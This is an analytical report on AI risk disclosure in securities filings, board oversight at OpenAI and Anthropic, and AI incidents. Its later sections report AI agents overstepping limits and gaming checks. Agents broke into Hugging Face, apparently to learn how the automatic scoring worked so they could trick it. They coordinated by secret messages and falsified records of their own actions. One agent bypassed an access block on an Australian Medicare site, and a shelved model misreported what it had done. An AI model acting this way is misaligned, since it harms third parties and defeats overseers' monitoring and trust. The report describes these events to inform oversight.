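Lenders have less to gain from Anthropic's growth, so we might expect them to focus more on what could go wrong. According to thezvi, Anthropic's bonds are rated BB+, one step below investment grade, and its junior debt seems to yield around 8.5%. That yield includes compensation for every way Anthropic might fail to pay, and most of that compensation could easily be for the ordinary risk that revenue won't keep up with the cloud contracts.

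### Which harms reach the filings

One prospectus can't show how well securities law gets companies in general to disclose AI risks. Allmendinger and colleagues tested this by comparing what companies disclosed with what later went wrong. They collected 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026 from three public databases of harm involving AI, and 18,229 filings by 328 companies that had provided or used the AI in at least one of these incidents.

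They sorted both the incidents and the warnings into the 24 risk types of the MIT AI Risk Repository. Then they checked whether the company had warned of that type of risk before the incident, and whether it afterwards reported the incident or warned of the risk in its next annual or quarterly report. They excluded most incidents because no company that files with the SEC was involved, and another 329 because the filings before or after the incident were missing, which left 1,901 incidents.

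| | Disclosed afterwards | Not disclosed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| **Disclosed before the incident** | 845 (44.5%) | 7 (0.4%) |
| **Not disclosed before** | 99 (5.2%) | 950 (50.0%) |

Half of the incidents therefore involved a type of risk that the company did not disclose either before or afterwards. Companies disclosed the risk type for 67% of system failures, such as false answers, security weaknesses and unreliable software, but for only 2% of what Allmendinger and colleagues call social system harms. This category covers damage to the supply of reliable information, political disinformation and surveillance, and the concentration of power.

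Two incidents involving Alphabet, Google's parent company, in November 2024 illustrate the difference. In one, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Alphabet had listed "harmful content" among the risks of AI in its January 2024 annual report, so the incident counts as disclosed. In the other, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60% to 80%, which threatened their income and press freedom. Alphabet did not mention that kind of harm in its annual report before the incident or in the one after it.

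The Gemini example also shows how little a company has to write for it to count as disclosure. Alphabet included "harmful content" in a list, and an investor couldn't have learned from that how often Gemini threatened people. When Alphabet revised the list the next February, it added violations of publicity rights and left "harmful content" unchanged.

Disclosure has improved quickly for some risks. The share of incidents that companies never disclosed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. For social system harms, the undisclosed share was 99% before 2024 and has been 96% since.

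Materiality explains much of this pattern. A fatal crash involving Tesla's driver-assistance software can lead to lawsuits and recalls, and Tesla had warned of the relevant risk before 93% of its incidents. Amazon had done so before only 8 of its 150. In one of the others, a warehouse robot punctured a can of bear repellent, injuring workers. The incident was serious for the workers, but its cost to Amazon was tiny relative to the company's revenue.

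Fraud fits less well. Companies never disclosed the risk in 42% of the fraud incidents, many of which involved criminals who used AI or advertised scams on a company's platform. The victims of a deepfake advertisement on Facebook lose their savings, but their losses are an externality for Facebook because US law largely protects it from liability for what others post.

### How far to trust the 50% and the 2%

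Companies that warn about many risks will match more incidents by chance. To allow for this, Allmendinger and colleagues ran 1,000 random shuffles of the risk types among each company's incidents in each year. If risk type made no difference, companies would have warned in advance of 54% of system failures and 29% of social system harms. They actually warned of 62% and 1%. The gap also appears within single companies. Alphabet had warned in advance of 66% of its system failures and none of its social system harms.

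The 2% is more sensitive to how broadly a warning counts, as the share of incidents that companies never disclosed shows.

| A warning counts if it mentions | All incidents | System failures | Social system harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| the same one of 24 risk types | 50% | 33% | 98% |
| the same one of seven broader areas | 42% | 33% | 58% |
| any harm from AI | 26% | 20% | 33% |

With seven areas, a warning that chatbots make mistakes would count as a warning about the Turkish news sites, because both belong to "misinformation". Allmendinger and colleagues have good reason to prefer the finer categories, but the broader ones raise the share of social system harms counted as disclosed from 2% to 42%. The order stays the same in every version.

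In other respects, the results may overstate how much the companies disclosed. Two AI models checked a sample of 94 matches, and each found that the warning described the actual harm in 89. But almost half of the valid matches relied on a general sentence about AI, like Alphabet's list, so a stricter test would count more incidents as undisclosed.

Language models did most of the coding. Claude Opus 5.5 labelled every incident and every passage about AI, and the smaller Claude Sonnet 5.5 labelled some of them again. A person also labelled 100 incidents and 100 passages. Allmendinger and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

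κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two coders agree on 95% of labels and would agree on 40% by luck, κ is 0.55 / 0.60, or about 0.92. Opus 5.5 scored 0.92 against the person on incidents and 0.89 on passages, both of which are high. The two models agreed less on which company had used the system, with κ as low as 0.66 in one of three runs. The human check is stronger evidence because both models come from Anthropic and may make the same mistakes, but it covered only about 1% of the incidents and probably included few social system harms.

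The databases depend on news coverage, so they miss unreported incidents. The comparison also leaves out private companies, which until recently included the most important developers. OpenAI appears in more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet. The paper is a preprint and has not yet been peer-reviewed.

### What companies change after an incident

Companies rarely change what they write about a risk after an incident. For 845 incidents, companies had warned about the risk beforehand and kept warning about it afterward. The wording did not change in 45% of these cases, and in another 44% it changed in ways unrelated to the risk. Companies themselves reported 33 of the 1,901 incidents, or fewer than 2%.

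In April 2026, hackers persuaded an AI support assistant on Instagram to hand over other people's accounts, including one that had belonged to the Obama White House. In its next quarterly report, published on 30 April, Meta changed its January warning that its AI projects "may introduce" new weaknesses to say that they "have introduced" them. It also added several mentions of AI agents, but its revised security warning did not refer to the attack.

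Companies also seldom start warning about a risk because of their own experience. Allmendinger and colleagues counted 972 times a company first disclosed a type of AI risk, and only 6% came within a year of a similar incident at that company. More than a quarter of the 972 came in the first three months of 2024, the first season of annual reports after ChatGPT, released in late 2022, had made AI a popular subject. The share of companies warning of any AI harm rose from 13% at the end of 2022 to 57% in the third quarter of 2026.

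This makes a risk factor a poor guide to which companies are dangerous. The same thing happened with cybersecurity warnings. Earlier research found that companies that warned of cyber risks were more likely to suffer breaches later, but the link weakened after SEC guidance in 2011 prompted companies to include such warnings whatever their exposure.

### Do investors price AI risk?

Investors might still know more than companies disclose in their filings. Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, looked for signs of this in share returns. Investors who dislike a risk and can't avoid it by diversifying will demand a higher return from shares exposed to it.

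Shen found 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles from 2016 to 2025 that mentioned both AI and risk, and used software to group them by topic. Shen used these topics to build daily measures of news about four kinds of risk: privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use, and social or environmental harm. Shen then estimated how strongly each company's shares reacted to unexpected changes in each measure, and tested whether the more sensitive shares earned higher returns.

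Only misinformation gave a consistent result. After adjusting for other known influences on returns, Shen found that an investor who bought the shares most sensitive to this risk and bet against the least sensitive would have earned an extra 0.49% to 0.57% a month, or roughly 6% to 7% a year. A related measure of the reward for bearing the risk was positive in all 30 versions of the main test.

The label is misleading, however. Shen found that most of the news on days when the misinformation measure peaked was about policy, such as the passage of the EU's AI Act and American executive orders. Shen interprets this to mean that these shares do well when AI policy becomes clearer, and that investors want compensation for holding them while it is uncertain. On that reading, investors are pricing what governments might do about AI rather than the damage from false information.

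The results also can't show that investors ignore AI accidents, because Shen couldn't derive a testable measure from news about system failures. Shen had expected investors to earn no extra return for bearing the risk of such failures, since most affect one company at a time. If an investor owns equal amounts of 500 companies and an AI failure halves the value of one, the investor loses 0.1%. The chance of failure could still lower that company's share price, but investors would have no reason to demand a higher return for a risk they can easily spread. OpenAI and Anthropic were also private throughout the period.

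Jiang and colleagues found that share prices react less to an AI incident when the company had already disclosed the risk, according to Allmendinger and colleagues. Investors may have allowed for the risk in advance. If an incident would cut a share's value by $10 and investors think it has a 10% chance of happening, they will already have taken $1 off the price, so the share falls by $9 when the incident happens. For advance pricing alone to halve the reaction, investors would have to have thought the incident had a 50% chance of happening, which they are unlikely to conclude from two words in a list. Companies that disclose AI risks may also tend to be large, so that one incident matters less to them.

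### Whose risks a filing should cover

American securities law requires companies to disclose what matters to investors, a standard called financial materiality. Its defenders argue that serious harm to other people eventually leads to fines, lawsuits or lost sales for the company, and so becomes material anyway. Supporters of impact materiality want companies to disclose the harm they do to others even if it never costs the company anything. Requiring both is called double materiality, and the EU applies it to reports on subjects such as climate change and working conditions. None of the ten topics in the EU's reporting standards specifically covers AI.

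Allmendinger and colleagues think their results support double materiality. If harm to others always affected the company too, filings should mention social system harms more than 2% of the time. When news becomes less reliable, for example, no particular person can sue, so the company may never bear the cost. Companies more often disclosed discrimination and privacy risks, where an identifiable victim can complain or claim compensation.

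A defender of the American rule could accept all of that and still say the filings were right. If the Turkish news sites' losses never cost Alphabet anything, its shareholders didn't need to know about them. Allmendinger and colleagues could see what companies disclosed but not what the incidents cost, and they admit that they can't tell whether an undisclosed harm cost the company nothing or a lot.

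Double materiality would also leave companies to judge which harms were important. Early evidence from Europe suggests they are less likely to treat harm to local communities as material than harm to workers or consumers. Investors also have little financial reason to respond to a harm that won't affect the share price, though a journalist or a regulator might.

There is some evidence that putting such facts in financial reports changes behaviour. After US law required mine operators to include their safety records in securities filings, injuries fell, even though the records were already public. But mining has standard counts of injuries and safety violations, and nobody has a similar count for damage to public debate.

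Allmendinger and colleagues suggest an alternative, which is to make more harms expensive for the companies responsible. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 7% of worldwide revenue for the practices it bans. For a company with $35 billion in revenue, about Anthropic's total for the year to September, the maximum is roughly $2.5 billion. Existing American rules would require the company to disclose a real chance of a fine that size, because investors would care about it. This approach works only for harms that a regulator can define and prove.

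### Reporting incidents to the SEC

Risk factors in annual reports describe what might happen. Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues proposed in 2025 that companies also report AI incidents that have happened, using Form 8-K, the form for announcing important events between regular reports. One model is the cybersecurity rule, which since 2023 has given listed companies four business days to report a cyber incident after deciding that it is material.

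A public report that names the company would be more useful to an insurer or a customer than the anonymised totals that California plans to publish. A company would also find it harder to keep describing a risk as hypothetical a few months after reporting an actual case of it.

But an AI rule that also applied only to material incidents would miss most of those in the databases. Amazon would not have had to report the warehouse robot. Anthropic, with more than $130 billion in cash and investments, could argue that an agent's break-in at another company was immaterial if it caused no known damage. The deadline in the cyber rule also runs only from when the company decides that an incident is material, which gives it some control over the timing. OpenAI, which expects to list by early 2027, was still private when its agents attacked Hugging Face, so an AI rule of this kind would not have covered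 that attack.

The SEC could avoid the first problem by listing events that companies must report regardless of how much the events cost them, as SB 53 does for critical safety incidents. That would break with its current approach, since it has declined to adopt AI-specific disclosure rules and relies on materiality instead.

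## Boards and executives: OpenAI from 2023 to 2026, and Anthropic's trust

Investors mostly have to rely on what a company publishes, but its directors can ask for unpublished test results, question the people who ran the tests, and dismiss the chief executive. David Hsu, who teaches at the Wharton School, told CBS News that the catastrophes described in Anthropic's prospectus are "a governance issue" and not an ordinary technology risk. Whether directors can govern that risk depends on what executives tell them, whether they understand it, and whether they have the power to act on it.

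### OpenAI's directors in 2023

OpenAI's board had great formal power in 2023. It ran a non-profit that controlled the business, and its members had no duty to increase profits. According to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*, chief executive Sam Altman had helped design this structure to protect the development of powerful AI from market pressure. In November 2023 the board dismissed him, saying he had not been consistently candid with it.

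Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed Altman, said on a podcast the following May that the board had learned about the release of ChatGPT from Twitter, and that Altman had not told directors he owned OpenAI's start-up fund. She also said he had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, which left them with almost no way to know how well those processes worked.

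The journalist Keach Hagey reported an example in 2025. Altman had told the board that a joint OpenAI and Microsoft safety panel had approved three new GPT-4 features. Toner had to ask for the paperwork to find out that the panel had approved only one, but she did not need to understand how GPT-4 worked.

Toner has an interest in defending the dismissal, and OpenAI disputes her version. The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust between Altman and the board, rather than to concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, or OpenAI's finances. It found that the directors had acted within their authority, but that Altman's conduct did not require them to remove him.

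The two accounts overlap more than they seem to, because directors who doubt what the chief executive tells them about safety could dismiss him without believing any particular product is dangerous. OpenAI never published the full review, so outsiders can't check how WilmerHale dealt with Toner's claims about the safety processes.

The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman but couldn't make the dismissal last. Microsoft, venture capitalists and OpenAI's own staff, many of whom held valuable shares, pressed for his return, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. He was back after five days. Investors, who are supposed to push a company towards caution, helped to defeat a board set up to resist commercial pressure. The directors had offered no public evidence of danger, so the board's opponents weren't choosing between safety and profit. Staff might have reacted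 differently to an alarming test result.

### The safety committee and its powers

OpenAI set up a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, with Altman as a member. He left the committee that September, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who studies attacks on AI models, became its chair.

The committee's powers now rest partly on agreements that OpenAI made with the attorneys general of California and Delaware in October 2025, when it reorganised its business under a non-profit foundation. The committee oversees how OpenAI develops and releases models. It can demand extra safeguards or stop a release, even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

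This gives the committee far better technical expertise than most boards have, but outsiders can't tell how it uses its powers. Kolter told the Associated Press in 2025 that he could not say whether the committee had ever stopped or changed a release, because its proceedings were confidential.

The agreements could also change. An expert quoted by Fortune (2026) said that if OpenAI's structure makes it hard to sell shares at a reasonable valuation, he would not be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to modify the agreements.

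The power to stop a release also has limits. Agents attacked Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, so the committee could have prevented the attack only if it had known enough about how OpenAI was running its tests.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The launch had been due in October. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing demanding tasks without help, according to Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, which relays the Wall Street Journal's interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems.

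Jain said internal tests had found that the new model was dishonest with users more often than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and hadn't done. In the tests, it also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

She described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and stopping it from being lazy. A model that asks for approval before every step rarely exceeds its authority, but it isn't much use to someone who wants to leave it working overnight. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models, but OpenAI decided the improvement wasn't worth the loss of honesty and restraint.

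To make this decision, OpenAI only had to see that the new model did worse than the old one on the same tests. The published accounts don't include how much worse it did.

It is also unclear who made the decision. Jain explained it publicly, and an earlier report said that OpenAI's researchers had raised safety concerns. But Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, and Reporter.gr attribute the decision only to the company. The safety committee may have ordered it, approved it, or heard about it afterwards. So although the case is good evidence that OpenAI can hold back a model, it is only weak evidence that its directors can make it do so.

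OpenAI gave something up by being cautious, because it made the announcement a day before its annual developer conference. But it had introduced two other models the week before and promised more soon, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. By December, AISI had tested GPT-6.2 Astra.

Customers would also have disliked both faults. If an agent falsely tells the accountancy firm that it has filed a tax return, the firm pays the penalty and may cancel its subscription. OpenAI would have less commercial reason to hold back a model that did its work perfectly but also helped criminals attack hospitals.

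Jain also said OpenAI has an "extremely high bar" for models it ships to users. Staff can still use a model inside the company when it is withheld from customers, and Anthropic considers internal use the more likely route to a catastrophe from misalignment.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders

During the OpenAI crisis, Anthropic's investors and customers asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic, and he told them it could not. Anthropic's structure has since become more complicated. The company has five classes of shares and offered only one to the public (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

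| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share, together 49.9% on general matters | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Limited matters only | No |
| F | Founder LLC, a company run by the seven founders | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Google and Amazon | Almost none | Yes |
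| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |

The founders decide by majority vote how to use the Class F share, with one vote each, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Four founders can therefore outvote all public investors on general matters, including the election of the directors the trust doesn't choose.

The trust is meant to have five members with no financial interest in Anthropic. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* lists their fields as AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trust cannot dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei. It would have to elect directors willing to dismiss him.

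Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and a stated public purpose. According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), that purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. This legal form protects directors who turn down profitable but dangerous work, but it doesn't require them to turn it down. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over how directors strike this balance, so a patient harmed in an AI attack on a hospital could not bring such a suit.

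The trustees get some information about risk. CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body* says they advise Anthropic's leaders on major decisions about AI risks. When Anthropic adopted its first safety policy in 2023, it said the board would consult the trust before changing the policy, according to *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy*. Consultation depends heavily on what executives choose to bring up, which was Toner's complaint about OpenAI.

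The trustees' ability to interpret technical evidence is harder to judge. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, is a global health leader. Other members include former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke, national security expert Richard Fontaine, and physicist Christopher Stubbs. These four have plenty of experience with large institutions and scientific evidence, but none built their reputation in AI safety. thezvi calls the trust a good governance body, not an AI safety body.

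The board also has a safety and risk committee. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, its two members are Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

People have argued for years about whether the trust could prevail in a conflict with the company. A 2024 critique, *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, argued that shareholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not published the details. In June 2026 Fortune described a paper that preferred Anthropic's structure to OpenAI's, despite what the magazine called a kill switch held by a supermajority of investors. After reading the prospectus, thezvi concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

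The structure therefore gives Anthropic's founders good protection if they want to slow down and investors want to speed up. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* quotes the company's warning to investors that its decisions may conflict with their "short, medium or long-term financial interests". The public has less protection if the founders want to go too fast.

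The founders also have money at stake. Each holds more than 240 million Class A shares, including some options, worth about $20 billion at the offer price of $83. They have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, which would leave each with about $4 billion. Employees' special votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity, according to thezvi, so the staff with the most special votes may be those who care least about the share price.

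Anthropic's suppliers could still put pressure on it without votes, as Microsoft did with OpenAI in 2023. Zinner (2026) reports in *Anthropic After the IPO* that Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares and may provide another $10 billion in financing, subject to conditions. Broadcom supplies Anthropic with computing equipment, offers to finance some of the payments, and bought about $1 billion of shares.

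The trust's control of the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, so its committee for nominating directors need not be independent. Anthropic has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee. She is Anthropic's president, a founder and Dario Amodei's sister.

### The duty to monitor

OpenAI's and Anthropic's businesses are both Delaware corporations, and Delaware law requires directors to try in good faith to monitor the company. The duty comes from the 1996 *Caremark* case, in which a healthcare company had paid about $250 million after employees were accused of illegally paying doctors for referrals. The court said that directors must try in good faith to ensure the company has a system for reporting problems to them. Under later decisions, directors can be liable if they made no effort to set up such a system, or if they set one up and consciously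 ignored it.

For more than two decades, shareholders rarely got far with these claims. Then in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a lawsuit go ahead against directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. Managers had received positive tests for listeria, a dangerous bacterium, but the board's minutes showed no regular discussion of food safety. The board had no food safety committee and did not require managers to report such results. The court held that a company that sells only food must have some board-level system for monitoring food safety.

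A lower Delaware court applied this reasoning to Boeing in 2021, after two crashes of its 737 MAX had killed 346 people. Shareholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety and that the directors had no regular process for discussing it. The court let the main claim proceed, and the directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid. The money went to Boeing, because shareholders bring these lawsuits on the company's behalf, and the victims' families had to claim separately.

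The directors of an AI developer could be liable if they never ask about safety tests and an agent then causes a disaster. If they receive a report every month, learn that the agent exceeded its authority in 5% of tests, discuss this for two hours and approve the release, they are probably not liable, even if the decision looks terrible afterwards.

Delaware courts require evidence of bad faith because judges are poorly placed to decide whether 5% was acceptable, almost any warning looks obvious after an accident, and few people would want to be directors if one honest mistake could cost them everything they owned. Courts can find bad faith more easily in a complete lack of monitoring than in a poor decision.

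The duty is also weaker if the company has broken no law. In 2022, the court dismissed a claim against directors of SolarWinds, a software company whose product hackers had used to attack its customers. The judge thought the board's reporting on cybersecurity was poor but found no bad faith, and noted that successful claims had typically involved lawbreaking. This makes SB 53 more useful than its $1 million penalties suggest. A large developer that ignores its own safety framework now breaks California law, so directors who knowingly allow this would be easier to sue.

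A 2023 court decision about McDonald's gave executives a similar duty within their own areas of responsibility. A head of safety could also be liable if they learned that agents were escaping from tests and deliberately told nobody.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, the day after OpenAI's announcement about GPT-6.1 Astra, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control:

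- **Internal controls** monitor models during training and use, including for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep them from breaking into other systems.
- **An internal team** checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- **An external auditor or evaluator** makes its own assessment of the controls.
- **An independent board committee** receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

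This could give directors better information, because an auditor that reports directly to a committee can tell it about a failed control without going through the executive responsible. But the accord does not specify a common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so a finding that the controls work could mean different things at different companies.

The committee's independence may also be limited in practice. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, so directors who block one of his models would depend on him to keep their seats.

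The accord creates no new legal requirements, and Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as voluntary self-policing. Delaware law might still give it some force. A director on the new committee who received an auditor's warning and deliberately ignored it would be close to the second kind of failure in *Caremark*. The accord could therefore make it harder for directors to claim ignorance.

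The White House followed up on 3 December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They "will aim" to have the board committee meet by that January date to review compliance. These deadlines make it easier to notice if a company does nothing, but they don't commit anyone to publishing the auditor's findings.

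### Directors of companies that only use AI

Most boards oversee companies that buy AI rather than develop it, such as banks, hospitals and retailers, and many of these boards know little about it. In a 2025 survey of nearly 700 directors and executives in 56 countries, Deloitte found that 66% thought their boards had limited or no knowledge or experience of AI, down from 79% in its previous survey. The share who said AI was not on the board's agenda fell from 45% to 31%.

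More boards also discuss AI than assign responsibility for it. The National Association of Corporate Directors, an American membership body, found in 2025 that 62% of boards set aside time to discuss AI, but only 27% had added AI oversight to a committee's charter. These are people's opinions of their own boards, and a director could be rated knowledgeable for knowing AI's commercial uses without understanding its risks.

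Directors can still ask useful questions without being able to read a system card:

- Which AI systems can send money, delete files or contact clients without a person's approval?
- How many mistakes did they make last quarter, and who noticed them?
- How quickly could staff switch one off, and when did they last try?
- If an agent caused a large loss, how much would the developer and the insurers pay?
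- What would the company do if the developer changed or withdrew the model tomorrow?

The accountancy firm's agent could cause a $2 million loss by leaking files, and the contract limits the developer's share to $60,000. If the firm's insurance would pay $1 million, the directors can work out that the firm would have to pay the remaining $940,000 itself. They still don't know how likely a leak is, but they can judge whether the firm could survive the loss, and they can buy more insurance or stop the agent from sending emails.

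The answers can also mislead them. A manager who reports no mistakes last quarter may have a reliable system or may not have checked. Like a buyer's own tests, the answers cover only the company's own use of the model.

### Expert committees and auditors

It would be unfair to expect directors to understand AI models better than they understand other complicated things. Few bank directors could rebuild the bank's risk models, and few airline directors could inspect an engine, so they rely on specialists. The largest American banks must have a risk committee that includes at least one experienced risk manager, and listed companies must disclose whether their audit committee includes a financial expert. OpenAI's committee, chaired by a machine-learning professor, follows the same approach.

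Directors who don't understand AI may still be able to assess its risks, because a board can hire experts and get a second opinion if it doesn't trust the first. But specialists are most useful to directors when their profession agrees on what to measure. An accountant can tell an audit committee that the accounts break a particular rule, and Narasimhan's company can run a clinical trial before it sells a drug. An AI auditor can report how a model behaved in tests, but there is no agreed standard for how often an agent may exceed its authority before a company should hold it back.

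Even with established standards, a board committee can act only on the information it receives. Boeing's board created an aerospace safety committee in August 2019, after the second 737 MAX crash. In January 2024, a panel blew off another 737 MAX in flight because workers had removed it at the factory and put it back without its bolts. Investigators found that nobody had recorded the removal, so managers, auditors and directors had no document to read.

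## The attack on Hugging Face: who learned what, and how customers reacted

Boeing's managers had no record of the missing bolts. At OpenAI, staff saw warning signs weeks before the company's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, but the leaders responsible for security didn't understand what was happening. Customers, insurers and investors found out even later. If market discipline works, they should then have penalized OpenAI for the attack.

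### Six weeks of disclosures

OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and of a research model it never planned to release. Between 11 and 13 July, agents running on these models broke into Hugging Face's systems. They ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private collections of code, according to OpenAI's technical report.

Hugging Face stopped the attack and announced it on 16 July. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company knew that AI agents had broken in, but not which model they ran on. It reported the attack to law enforcement and advised its users to replace their access tokens, which work like passwords.

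OpenAI was one of those users. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to find out whether the attack had affected its data. Two days later, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's own network, where the agents were still active. On 20 July, OpenAI concluded that its agents were the likely attackers. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, explains that OpenAI had asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

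California's complaint against OpenAI says Hugging Face broke the news, while OpenAI stresses that its own alert started the search. In both accounts, OpenAI had to talk to Hugging Face to make the connection, which it did a week after the attack ended.

| Date | Who disclosed it | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face | AI agents had broken in and reached some internal data and credentials |
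| 21 July | OpenAI | The agents were its own, and it had been testing their hacking skills |
| 28 July | OpenAI | The agents had also used four accounts on four other services |
| 29 July | Hugging Face | A technical reconstruction, with evidence from its own systems |
| 5 August | OpenAI, at a security conference | The agents' unauthorised activity had begun in May |
| 26 August | OpenAI | Staff had seen warning signs and let the tests continue |
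| 26 August | METR and Redwood Research | About 1,200 agents had secretly exchanged messages, and 700 of them joined the attack |

The basic facts came out fairly quickly, but the facts about OpenAI's own mistakes took six weeks to emerge. In late May, one of its teams had seen agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to a hacking test, but the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. After the agents caused an outage on 4 July, OpenAI removed some of their access and resumed testing on 7 July. The leaders of the response did not know how much the agents had been communicating.

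OpenAI concedes in hindsight that some of these signals could have led it to respond earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) and IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) both led with the missed warnings. These are more useful to an outsider than the number of agents because they show how well OpenAI monitors its models. A customer who had read only the July announcements would not have known about the missed warnings.

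The explanation for the agents' break-in also changed. In July, OpenAI (2026) said that the agents had broken in to get the solutions to their test. METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, told Forlini that the agents could already produce the answers and had broken in mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked, so that they could trick it into accepting those answers.

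### What the outside investigators could check

OpenAI invited two METR employees and Redwood's chief scientist to investigate. They spent six days at OpenAI, four more than planned, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, including written reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board. They also talked to nine researchers in some depth. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of GPT-5.6 Sol, worth about $400,000, to analyse the data.

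To find out how much they were missing, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. They concluded that they had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board.

They could not question the research model that did most of the attacking, and OpenAI said that its own researchers couldn't either. They had to ask OpenAI for data instead of searching its systems themselves. OpenAI chose the dates they covered. It could also remove non-public information from their report, and it removed some details of how it had trained and used the research model.

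In about 7% of the transcripts used as evidence, agents had falsified some of the records of their own actions. The falsifications Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests, but they might have missed subtler ones. There was far too much text for the three of them to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They caught it making mistakes and could not rule out that it had misled them.

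Wijk and colleagues' agreement with OpenAI also left out much of what an insurer would want to know. They did not investigate whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, which bears on frequency, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, which bears on severity. They also did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or its plans to fix them. OpenAI covers some of this in its own report and says outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, validated its key findings. But Wijk and colleagues did not see that report before publication and did not check its claims.

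According to The Decoder, METR says a thorough investigation would require running every model involved, trying to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, and searching the training data for earlier cases. Wijk and colleagues got the transcripts and interviews but not the access needed for these steps. Even so, few outsiders have seen so much of a frontier developer's internal records, and the team thinks the investigation sets an excellent precedent.

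### Ninety-eight days in Australia

After the attack, OpenAI reviewed its agents' past behaviour and found that one had broken into an Australian government website in June. OpenAI had asked the agent to research public spending on medicines. When a statistics website run for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, blocked its access to some information, the agent bypassed the block and read non-public files.

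| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent breaks in | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date | 55 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails the agency that runs the website | 84 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office finds out | 93 |
| 24 September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, tells the public | 98 |

Most of these dates come from government emails and text messages described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. OpenAI had to search billions of test and training runs, which helps explain the first 55 days. It told the Australian government it spent the next 29 days "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

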